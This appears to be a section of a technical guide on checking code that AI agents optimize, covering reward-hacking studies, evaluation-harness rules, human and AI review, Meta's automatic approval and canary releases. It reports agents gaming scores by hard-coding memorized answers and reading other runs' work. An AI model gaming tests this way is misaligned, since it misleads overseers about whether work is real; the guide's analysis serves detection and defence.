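An agent can also improve the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, even without breaking any rule. AI researchers call this *reward hacking* or specification gaming. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports an example on a problem from a real app that helps people memorize the Quran. The agent's program receives an error-prone transcript of a recording. It has to identify the verses and divide the transcript between them, or report that the recording is not a recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for these three tasks, so lower is better. An empty program scores 2.0.

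Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, each made three runs. Both had the same instructions, blank starting file and limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The loop measured every change on the same 258 recordings.

| Run | Best score | Experiments | Memorized answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 0 |
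| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 41 |

Codex's average score was about a tenth of Claude Code's (0.007 against 0.078, where lower is better), but all six runs had arrived at the same general method. After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, with scores between 0.026 and 0.044. Claude Code then stopped and described its remaining errors as impossible to fix, whereas Codex went on to add special cases for individual recordings, which the instructions did not forbid. The last column counts the verse numbers written directly into each final program. Claude Code's programs contained none, though a few of those in Codex's may have had a legitimate use.

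Askarbekuly and colleagues then wrote down their predictions and repeated the experiment with a stricter harness. They set aside 107 of the recordings for a final test, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the final test, and isolated the runs from one another. None of Codex's programs contained memorized answers this time.

| Average over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
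|---|---|---|
| Held-out error in identifying and dividing verses | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Full held-out score | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Median full held-out score | 0.131 | 0.087 |

Contrary to expectations, Codex's programs did better at identifying and dividing verses on new recordings, and its three runs were more alike. Its average full score was worse because one of its programs mistook a single recording for a recitation. The final test contained only two recordings that weren't recitations, so this mistake added 0.5 to the run's score and 0.17 to Codex's average.

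Because four things changed at once, nobody can say which ended the memorization. Withholding the answers left less to memorize, and the final test made memorizing useless, so telling the agents about the test may have contributed little. The samples are also small, with three runs per agent on one task, so Askarbekuly and colleagues treat the results as describing these programs, not how either agent usually behaves.

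The best program has since replaced the app's hand-built one. Its error on the held-out recordings was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old program, another apparent tenfold gain. But 0.5 of the old program's error comes from one misjudged recording of the rare kind. On the other two jobs, the errors were about 0.26 for the old program and 0.08 for the new one, about a threefold difference. Nobody had tuned the old program for this score, and the new program's error is probably a little understated because Askarbekuly and colleagues chose the winner after seeing the held-out results.

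*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same problem in much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. The agent can see tests that check each required feature separately. Hidden tests use the same features together, as a real user would, and the benchmark measures the difference between the two pass rates. One database program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

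Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the hidden tests could distinguish good programs from bad. The gap between visible and hidden test scores tended to be larger for weaker models and larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the gap in the worst tenth of runs grows by 27 or 28 points for each tenfold increase in program size. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

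In one run, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that contained memorized answers and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the second program because its visible score was higher. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for one database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

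Zhao and colleagues apply the term "reward hacking" too broadly when they use it for the whole gap. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but failed together, which could equally be honest but incomplete work. The same caution applies to their earlier study of GPU code, which the paper includes. In that study, 73.8% of the optimizations made a piece of code faster by itself but did not speed up the training of a whole model. Some of the agents had gamed the score. Others may have achieved a real gain in a part that takes too little of the total time to matter, as Amdahl's law predicts.

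The trend matters more than the distinction to a team deciding whether to accept a batch. In the GPU study, more tasks improved on the visible score than in real use, and the gap grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Asking the agent to review its own history for signs of gaming helped in some settings and made things worse in others.

A hardware limit can catch some gaming without hidden tests. If the limit for a task is 50 ms and a program's reported time is 40 ms, either the limit is wrong or the program has not done all the work. Lin and colleagues send every such result for inspection. They also check for programs that hide work from the timer, reuse earlier answers or interfere with the measurement. When they ran an optimization agent on their 235 tasks, these checks together flagged 14.5% of its submissions.

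The limit catches only extreme cases. Some programs in the tests were ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still more than ten times slower than the limit, so a program could skip much of its work without crossing it. A correct program may also cross the limit, because the calculation uses only the size of the data and ignores patterns that might allow a shortcut. Ordinary software rarely has a precise limit, but a rough one can help. Suppose a template engine has to write a 100-kilobyte page to memory that accepts 10 gigabytes per second. The write takes at least 10 microseconds, so a benchmark result of 2 microseconds needs an explanation.

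### Rules for the harness

These studies support four rules, which a team can apply before it knows anything about the code in the batch.

**The evaluator should be frozen**, so that the agent cannot change the tests, the data, the timing script or the rule for keeping changes. Woo kept the held-out problems and their scoring code outside the agents' files, then searched the history of all 83 runs and found no change to a frozen file. Freezing doesn't correct a bad measure. In the Quran study, Codex never altered the evaluator, but its first scores were still misleading.

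A team that wants several runs to count as independent evidence has to keep them apart. During the Quran study, a Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. Nobody had told the agents not to do this. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs and gave each new one a fresh copy of the files, without the history of other runs or the final test. They also recommend checking the agent's own memory and settings. Isolated runs can need more computation, however. In Woo's work on finding stable structures, runs that could read earlier runs' records needed about a third as many force calculations as the standard method, while isolated runs with the same model and starting point needed about 60% as many. A team that only wants faster code can let its agents share what they learn, as long as they can't access the final test.

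**A held-out workload should be used only once.** If a useless batch has a 5% chance of passing and the agent may try again after each failure, its chance of passing at least once in 20 tries is 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore reject a candidate that fails its held-out test and do not return the result to the search. Tsypin and colleagues used their validation structures throughout the search, so those structures were no longer held out, but they kept the four other sets for the end. Five programs that had passed every earlier check failed Woo's final test. One appeared to need only 438 force calculations per reaction, but it had stopped too early on some reactions, and the penalty for those failures raised the figure to 1,109. A busy web service can collect a new held-out workload every day, whereas a library with few users may have to ration its examples.

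**Fix the acceptance rule in advance.** In the second part of the Quran study, Claude Code wins by the average full score and Codex by the median. Somebody who chose the measure afterwards could have declared either the winner. A rule for a batch of template-engine changes might look like this, with numbers that the team would choose for itself:

```
Before the search
  Baseline       the version now in production, with the same settings
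  Final sample   5,000 recorded pages from shops that the search never uses

Accept the batch only if
  1. every page matches the old output
  2. the 95% interval for the time saved lies entirely above 5%
  3. no group of pages becomes more than 2% slower
  4. peak memory grows by less than 5%

After the search
  Run the old and new versions alternately on the final sample.
  If any condition fails, reject the batch. Another attempt needs
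  a new final sample.
```

The second condition requires more than a gain above zero because a saving of 0.1% is unlikely to justify the work of checking and maintaining code that nobody fully understands. The third condition requires enough pages in each group to measure a 2% change, or noise alone will cause some groups to fail. Because the sample consists of past requests, the team still has to measure the new version on live traffic.

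## What people should still review and what can be approved automatically

The tests, proofs and benchmarks described so far all depend on a few short files, which contain the rules for what counts as the same output, the script that compares the versions, and the choice of inputs. A fault in one optimized function usually affects only what that function does, but a fault in the comparison script can let through every faulty change in the batch. For example, if the script removes spaces from both outputs before comparing them, it will never detect a lost space. A reviewer with one day for a batch should therefore begin with these files.

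### What to read first

The specification for an optimization can be short. It lists the outputs, side effects and error messages that must stay the same, the differences the team will accept, and the inputs the program must handle. The reviewer reads it like the statement of a theorem, looking mainly for anything it leaves out, such as malformed templates in the list of inputs.

The reviewer then reads the harness and tests it in two ways. First, the reviewer uses it to compare the old version with itself. The harness should report identical output and no clear gain in speed. If it reports a 3% gain, the timing script is biased towards whichever version it treats as new. Second, the reviewer puts a known fault into the optimized version. If the harness passes the faulty version, the team has to repair the harness and run the batch through it again.

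The log can expose problems that the finished code hides. Suppose it contains these two entries:

```
Attempt 41   Skip the check for a missing brace            1 test failed
Attempt 42   Skip the check unless the tag is "assign"     kept, 0.8% faster
```

Judging by the log, the agent seems to have added the exception for `assign` only because the failing test used an `assign` tag. From the diff alone, a reviewer could think that tag needed special care. A reviewer who notices the reason in the log can try the same malformed input with other tags. The log also records the number of attempts, which the team needs to judge how much of the gain is luck. The reviewer should rely more on what the harness recorded, such as scores and test results, than on the agent's explanations.

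### Changes that need a human reader

For some kinds of change, passing the tests is weaker evidence than usual, so a person should read them in full.

| What changed | Why the tests may miss a fault |
|---|---|
| An interface, such as a function name or file format that other programs use | Those programs are often outside the project, so its tests don't run them |
| A dependency, meaning code from an outside package | One new line in the diff can bring in thousands of lines that other people may later alter |
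| A permission to use files, the network or passwords | The tests use the access as intended, while an attacker would not |
| Memory-unsafe code, where a mistake can make the program read or overwrite unrelated data | The answers may be right until somebody sends a specially made input |
| Concurrent code | The fault may need a timing that the tests rarely produce |
| The tests, benchmark or build settings | The change can alter the result for the whole batch |

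Most optimizations need no new interface, dependency or permission, so any change that adds one requires an explanation. An optimization loop is more likely to introduce memory-unsafe code than any of these, because languages without memory checks tend to be fast. For example, Woo's agents rewrote parts of a Python library in C.

A script can flag most of these changes from the file names, the imported packages and the list of public functions. If it flags 12 of 93 changes and each takes an hour to read, the reviewer needs 12 hours instead of the 23 estimated earlier for the whole batch. The script can't show that the other 81 are safe. It would miss both of the changes that corrupted the shared "7" in the shopping-cart example.

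### Making a batch reviewable

Each commit should contain one idea. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), unrelated edits in one pull request create noise and make reviewers more likely to miss a critical change. The optimization loop helps by committing each attempt separately, but an agent may still tidy up nearby code while it speeds up a function. The maintainers can tell the agent not to do this, or ask it to split such commits before review.

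The team should then remove changes that add no measurable speed. Changes from late rounds of optimization are good candidates. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined public logs of agents improving machine-learning code. In the first two rounds, 70% of the attempted changes helped, with an average gain of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, with an average gain of 0.3%. The gains were usually in model quality, so the pattern may differ for running time.

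If most of the gain comes early, the simplest way to shorten a batch is to stop at an earlier commit. Suppose the first 30 of 93 commits provide nearly all the speedup. The loop has already tested and measured the version after commit 30 as a whole, whereas removing commits from the middle creates a new program that it hasn't tested.

To prune further, the team can remove one change from the finished version, measure the speed, and put the change back if the program slows down. It has to do this one change at a time, because two changes may provide the same benefit:

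```
With both stored copies      50 ms
Without copy A               50 ms
Without copy B               50 ms
Without either               60 ms
```

Each stored copy looks useless while the other is present, so a team that measured them separately and then removed both would make the code 10 ms slower. After removing one, the team has to measure the other again. The team can keep whichever copy needs simpler code.

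Asking a model which changes to keep is a poor substitute for measuring them. Ji and Ding also gave models two proposed changes, one of which had helped, and asked them to pick the better one. They counted only answers that stayed the same when the order of the two changes was swapped. These answers were right 82.8% of the time at the start of a run, but only 56.9% after three or more successful changes, when guessing would give 50%. Showing the models a few similar past attempts, with the change and its outcome on one line each, raised accuracy at this later stage to 83.5%. Adding reasons or summaries lowered it, which is another reason to keep a plain log.

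The remaining changes are easier to review in groups that use the same mechanism, because one question applies to the whole group.

| Mechanism | Question for every change in the group |
|---|---|
| Storing a result for reuse | Can anything change the answer without discarding the stored copy? |
| Searching for bytes instead of matching a pattern | Does the new code accept exactly the same strings, including malformed ones? |
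| Altering data in place instead of copying it | Does anything else still use the old data? |
| Leaving out a check | Which other part of the program makes the same check? |

The third question would catch the shopping-cart fault, since a reviewer who looked for other uses of the text would find the stored "7".

If two versions are equally fast, the team should take the simpler one. It can treat two versions as equally fast when the measured difference is smaller than a limit it chose before the search. With a limit of 0.5%, the team would reject a change that adds 200 lines and saves 0.3%.

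### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve produced a well-known example of an optimization that people can read. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if most of its processors are idle, so its idle processors are wasted. To reduce this waste, AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that ranks the available machines. The paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the whole function, which amounts to three lines of arithmetic:

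```
c     = processors the job needs / processors free on the machine
m     = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine
score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory

c      m     score
Machine 1   4 processors, 16 GB free   0.5    0.5    -3.0
Machine 2   4 processors, 80 GB free   0.5    0.1    -5.8
Machine 3   20 processors, 80 GB free  0.1    0.1    -2.2
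```

Under this rule alone, Borg would choose machine 3 because it has the highest score. The last two terms, m/c and c/m, add up to 2 when the job needs the same share of both resources, and to more otherwise. This is why machine 2 scores badly. Two such jobs would use all four of its free processors and leave 64 GB of memory that no other job could use.

An engineer can trace this rule in a few minutes, but reading it doesn't show how much capacity it saves. Google tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025, the rule had been in production for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

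Google chose the rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. According to the paper, the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. It was also safe to try new code here, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad score could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that was too small.

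Google checked less readable code more strictly. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention operation by 32% by editing compiler-generated code that people don't normally edit. During the search, Google compared each attempt with the original on random inputs. Afterwards, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. That much work is practical for one heavily used operation but would be hard to repeat for hundreds of small changes.

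Strange code or hardware can also be acceptable if there is a strong way to check it. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a later progress report, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a "counterintuitive" circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. For an earlier circuit change, Google had required verification that the circuit's function was unchanged, and its chip designers had checked the result. These are Google's own accounts of its successes, so they don't show how often it rejected AlphaEvolve's output.

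### Reading a random sample

After reading the flagged changes, people may want to read a random sample of the others, though a sample is poor at finding rare faults. If 5 of 93 changes are faulty and a reviewer reads 20 at random, the chance of missing all 5 is (73/93) × (72/92) × (71/91) × (70/90) × (69/89), or about 29%.

```
Chance of missing all five = 73/93 × 72/92 × 71/91 × 70/90 × 69/89
                           ≈ 0.29
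```

The reviewer therefore has a 29% chance of seeing no faulty change. To reduce this below 5%, they would have to read 42 changes. If only one change is faulty, a sample of 20 will miss it 78% of the time.

These figures are correct only if the reviewer recognizes every fault they read. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding no faults in the sample of 20 rises to about 56%.

A sample is more useful for finding out whether faults are common in the batch. If 12 of the 93 changes were faulty, a sample of 20 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. A clean sample is good evidence that fewer than 12 changes are faulty, provided the reviewer can recognize the faults, but it doesn't rule out five faulty ones. A fault in the sample suggests that there are others, so the team should read every change with the same mechanism or reject the batch, rather than correct only the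 change where the fault was found.

The choice has to be random for this arithmetic to hold. A reviewer who picks the shortest diffs learns mainly about short diffs.

### Finding the commit behind a fault

When a test or a user exposes a fault, the team can use *bisection*, the halving search described earlier, to find the commit that introduced it. With 93 commits, the number of candidates shrinks as follows.

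```
Suspects left, at most:  93 → 47 → 24 → 12 → 6 → 3 → 2 → 1
Tests used:               0    1    2    3   4   5   6   7
```

The method suits an optimization loop because every kept commit builds and passes the tests. But if one commit contains five ideas, the search stops at that commit and somebody has to separate the ideas by hand.

When a fault comes from two interacting changes, the search can miss one of them. If commit 12 introduces the shared "7" and commit 60 lengthens it in place, the search identifies only commit 60. To find commit 12, the team can apply commit 60's edit to earlier versions and search again. This takes up to six more tests for the 59 earlier commits, but it works only if the edit still fits the older code.

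A later change can also hide a fault. Suppose commit 20 introduces one, commit 41 stops the program from reaching the faulty code, and commit 71 makes it reachable again. The version halfway through the batch works, so the search continues in the second half and ends at commit 71. Undoing that commit makes the error disappear but leaves the fault from commit 20 in place.

Bisection also becomes slow if the fault is intermittent. If a faulty version fails in one run out of ten, a single successful run is weak evidence that the version is sound. The team needs 29 successful runs of a version to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%, and one wrong verdict sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction.

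### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta has gone further than most companies in approving changes without a human reader. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that diffs per developer grew by 51% in a year, and significant lines per human-submitted diff grew by 106%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

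Meta's RADAR system approves and *lands* (merges) low-risk diffs. Many of these diffs come from an AI tool that follows runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. A runbook diff must pass every stage in the table. If it fails one, a person reviews it.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Source eligibility | Over the past 60 days, the runbook has caused no production incidents, and people have seldom reverted or rejected its diffs |
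| Static rules | The diff touches no open-source code, no code covered by financial-reporting rules, and none that needs extra reviews |
| Risk score | A statistical model ranks the diff among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record |
| Model-based review | A language model classifies every change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 |
| Deterministic validation | Checks with fixed rules, such as automated builds and tests, give an acceptable result |
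| Delayed landing | Nobody rejects the diff during a waiting period |

Meta also caps the diffs each runbook can land in a day at between 10 and 2,000. It bars runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that test infrastructure doesn't change without human oversight. If a tool applies a fully specified edit without a language model, people approve the tool once, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the model-based review. Programmers similarly trust a compiler's rule instead of checking each use of it.

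At the time of the report, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. The revert rate for the diffs it reviewed was one third that of other diffs, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth.

RADAR selects diffs that were unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk score that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs would cause 40% of the incidents, so a flagged diff would be 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged diff. Setting aside the flagged diffs would lower the incident rate among the rest even if the later stages caught nothing. They acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal. To measure RADAR's effect, Meta would have to assign eligible diffs at random to RADAR or to human review.

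Meta later relaxed the risk-score threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe. But they report the revert and incident rates only for all reviewed diffs together, so a rise after the change might not show in the total.

RADAR would probably send much machine-optimized code to human reviewers. Its model-based review disqualifies a diff if it finds a performance risk, a substantial structural change or a high complexity score. Replacing Liquid's scanner would almost certainly count as a substantial structural change, though the table of stored integers might pass. A runbook's good record is also stronger evidence when the runbook does the same narrow job each time, while an agent searching for any possible speedup may do something new on every run. Meta can also catch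 some faults after approval through canary releases and monitoring, but the maintainers of a library such as Liquid can't do that for everyone who installs it.

Other teams could still copy parts of the design. They could let an optimization loop merge one kind of change without review, such as removing a duplicate calculation, after people have approved many examples of it. They could also limit the number of automatic changes per day and revoke the permission after the first incident.

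### AI reviewers

A language model can read all 93 changes in a batch for a few dollars, but it misses many faults, especially in code that has already passed the tests. Every change kept by an optimization loop has passed them.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied this situation with 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 had passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stricter checks. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the project and run tests. The table leaves out the medium setting.

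| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Suppose Opus at high effort reviewed the batch with five faulty changes and had the same error rates. It would cost about $11, catch an average of 2.7 of the five faulty changes and wrongly reject five good ones. If its mistakes were independent, it would catch all five only about 5% of the time. It would help a person decide what to read, but the team couldn't treat its approval as proof that a change is sound.

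The true error rates could be lower than this. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may have checked for something that was not in the original request. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct decisions, and without those 32 patches the evidence that more effort helps is weak. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer as a gate, so the unfavourable result runs against their commercial interest.

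AI reviewers also miss many bugs in ordinary pull requests. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into a Python project. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judges an AI reviewer by how sensible its comments look could therefore overestimate how many bugs it finds. The other reviewers used models such as GPT-5.2, and newer ones might do better. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people and not decide what to merge.

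Models did even worse in Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), where they were right 53% of the time when asked whether finished code was correct. In the main experiment, agents completed an average of 51% of chains of 20 requests, each of which built on the agent's earlier code. This rose to 59% when agents learned after each failure only that their work had failed a hidden test, and could attempt one repair. Even this brief message helped because it came from a check that did not depend on the agent's own judgment. However, the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke.

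Using the same model as author and reviewer creates a further problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family tend to share blind spots because they have similar training. If an author and a reviewer each overlook 45% of the same kind of fault, and do so independently, about 20% get past both. If they overlook exactly the same faults, 45% get past, and the reviewer adds nothing. For example, a model that wrongly believes Ruby's trimming function removes only visible spaces may write code that keeps null bytes and then approve it. (In cpakman's proposal, AI reviewers did notice this mistake.)

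The argument is plausible, but changing the model doesn't guarantee better reviews. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming-contest problems and review each other's programs. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table gives the share of programs that were correct.

| Author | No review | Review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Review by GPT-5.5 |
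|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three others. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it also fixed three but broke 13. GPT-5.5 improved its own programs by reviewing them, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes on a second reading. Those programs improved more when Claude reviewed them, but Claude was also the stronger programmer on these problems. The experiment therefore can't show whether the larger improvement came from using a different reviewer or a better one.

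The old version of optimized code gives the reviewer an outside standard for checking the new one. The team can ask the reviewer for an input on which the two versions differ, rather than whether the change is correct, and then run both versions on that input. If the outputs differ, a person can examine the case and add it to the tests, whichever model proposed it. If they match, that false alarm has taken a few seconds of computer time.

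## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Some faults appear only when real users depend on the code. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, reports that most of the company's incidents start with a release of new software or a new configuration. A *staged release* gives new code a little real work at first, and more only if the measurements stay good. This reduces the number of people a fault affects, provided the team waits long enough between stages for trouble to appear and looks for it. It doesn't make a fault less likely, as Amazon engineer Marc Brooker (2022) points out.

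Suppose a company's template engine renders 1,000 shop pages a second, and its team has just merged a batch of 93 optimizations. The batch might go through these stages:

| Stage | What the team compares | Who or what decides | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Both versions' answers to the same request | A script stops at any mismatch, and a person judges it | Faults in actions that the shadow copy may not take |
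| Canary release, 1% of requests | Errors, speed and memory in the new and old groups | A fixed rule continues or rolls back, and a person handles unclear cases | Rare faults and small increases in errors |
| Expansion to 5%, 25% and 50% | The same, plus sales and the load on shared databases | The same rule, with a person approving each step | Slow memory growth and seasonal inputs |
| Full release | The new code's results with its own past results | Alarms call an engineer | Faults that need an unusual input or date |
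| Rollback | Measurements before and after the return to the old version | A fixed rule in clear cases, otherwise an engineer | Harm already done |

### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the service sends a copy of each real request to the new code, but users receive only the old version's answer. Unlike a replay of recorded traffic, shadow running tests the new code on current requests and under current load.

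The old and new versions answer the same requests, so a single wrong answer can reveal a fault. Suppose a service handles 1,000 pages a second and the new code gets one page in 5,000 wrong. If the service copies every request to the new code, the first mismatch will appear after about five seconds on average. If it copies 1% of requests, the wait is about eight minutes. If it copies every request for a full day (86.4 million pages) and finds no mismatch, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about three wrong pages a day, provided that later requests resemble that day's.

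Some pages contain the current time or a random number, so even identical programs produce different pages. The team can find the parts that vary by running two copies of the old version and seeing where their pages differ. It can then leave those parts out of the comparison, though it would miss any fault in them.

Keles, Menon and colleagues, in *Closing the verification loop*, describe a shadow test at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. AI agents had written a replacement for Redis, a program that keeps data in memory for quick access. Datadog gave the replacement the same workload as a group of machines running Redis. Response times were similar, but the replacement used eight times as much memory, partly because it reserved an amount at startup that suited a small benchmark. An agent then made three changes that cut memory use by 87%, to roughly Redis's level.

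Shadow running can't realistically test the code that sends emails or charges cards, because the shadow copy must not do either, as with replayed traffic. Google also warns that a shared cache can make the new version look faster than it is if the old version has just loaded the same data. And if the shadow copy runs on the same machines as the live service, it can slow that service down.

### Canary release

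In a *canary release*, a small share of users get answers from the new code (the canary), while a control group stays on the old version. *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) describes Google's system for judging canaries automatically. The system checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, so it doesn't attribute a database failure that affects both groups to the new code. But a bad canary can also harm the control, for example by overloading a database that both use, so Google recommends checking fixed limits as well.

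An *error budget* is the number of failures a service can have in a period and still meet its reliability target. Suppose the template engine is allowed to fail on 0.2% of requests over 30 days and normally fails on 0.1%.

```
Requests in 30 days           2.592 billion
Failures allowed (0.2%)       5.18 million
Normal failures (0.1%)        2.59 million
Left for faulty releases      2.59 million

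If the new code fails on 20% of its requests:
  All traffic   200 failures a second   uses the rest in 3.6 hours
  5% canary      10 failures a second   uses the rest in 3 days
  1% canary       2 failures a second   uses the rest in 15 days
```

When a canary receives 5% of traffic, a 20% error rate in the new code adds only one percentage point to the service's overall error rate. This protects users but makes the fault harder to see, so the team must measure the canary and the control separately. Google notes that an error budget based on availability leaves out harm such as a data leak. It would also count a page with the wrong price as a success.

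There is some evidence that canary releases help. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. This is Waze's estimate about its own services, and it implies that most incidents would still happen.

### How long a canary has to run

How long a canary needs to run depends mainly on the size of the error increase the team wants to detect. Suppose the old version fails on 0.10% of requests and the new one on 0.12%. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase (the test's *power*).

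```
p = 0.0010   error rate of the old version
q = 0.0012   error rate of the new version

Requests in each group
  = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²
  = 7.84 × 0.002198 / 0.00000004
  ≈ 431,000
```

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required power. A 1% canary receives 10 requests a second, so it needs about 12 hours to collect enough requests. The table shows how this time changes with the size of the fault.

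| Error rate of the new code | Requests in each group | Time for a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1.64 million | 46 hours |
| 0.12% | 431,000 | 12 hours |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.50% | 2,900 | 5 minutes |
| 20% | about 30 | 3 seconds |

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends a 1% canary for finding faults such as a fivefold increase in crashes, but not for finding subtle differences.

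A 5% canary would detect the 0.12% rate in 2.4 hours, but would expose five times as many users at a time. The team can also use all the remaining traffic as the control, which reduces the 12 hours to about 6.6. But the control's machines may then differ from the canary's in age or location, and the team could mistake a result of those differences for a fault. A smaller control group on matching machines avoids this problem.

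These times, like the rule of three, assume independent requests, so a canary may need to run longer if the same users keep reloading broken pages. It should also run through the busiest hours, because performance faults often appear only under heavy load.

Measuring more things increases the number of false alarms. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures. With twelve independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless batch still has a 46% chance of setting off at least one. Checking every few minutes makes false alarms more likely, so the team needs a stricter threshold for each check.

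Google strongly advises running one canary at a time. Giving each of the 93 changes its own 12-hour canary would take the team nearly seven weeks. Releasing them together takes 12 hours, but if the result is bad, the team won't know which change caused it. A compromise is to release the changes in a few groups. For example, one group could be all the changes that store results for reuse.

### Faults that a canary misses

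Suppose a fault affects one request in a million. A 1% canary that handles 432,000 requests in 12 hours has only a 35% chance of triggering it. A single failure would be hard to spot among about 430 ordinary errors. After full release, the same fault would break about 86 pages a day.

A fault that affects one group of customers can be just as hard to see. Suppose 0.02% of requests come from shops with hyphenated tag names, and the new code fails on all of them. The canary's error rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, which takes 12 hours to detect. If the team measures those shops separately, it will see a failure about every eight minutes, and three in a row would be convincing within half an hour. However, the team has to think of the group in advance.

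How the service chooses its canary users also matters. If it puts 1% of shops in the canary, it has a 99% chance of missing a fault that affects only one shop. Choosing requests at random instead sends some of every busy shop's traffic to the new code, but a customer may get one page from the new code and the next from the old. If the new code saves incorrect data, the old code may read it, and the error may appear in the control group.

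Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, now sends some changes to its free customers first, according to its account of its improved release process. This protects paying customers, but the first stage can't reveal a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

A staged release can also finish before anything triggers the fault. In June 2025, a new check on customers' usage limits caused a worldwide Google Cloud outage. Google had released the code region by region, but no request reached the faulty part during that time, according to the company's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google added the check on 29 May, and the triggering data arrived on 12 June (Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, 2025). That data contained blank fields and spread around the world within seconds, so the program crashed everywhere.

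Optimized code often contains special routes for particular inputs. During the canary release, the team can count how often the program uses each new route. If the program never uses one of them, a clean result is no evidence that the route works, and the team should test it with artificial requests before expanding the release.

### What to monitor

Average speed can improve while some users wait much longer. *Tail latency* is the response time of the slowest requests, such as the slowest 1%.

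```
                         Old version    New version
99 requests in 100       10 ms          5 ms
1 request in 100         20 ms          400 ms
Average                  10.1 ms        8.95 ms
```

The average request time falls by 11%, but one request in a hundred takes 20 times as long. A page that needs 20 requests has an 18% chance of at least one slow one.

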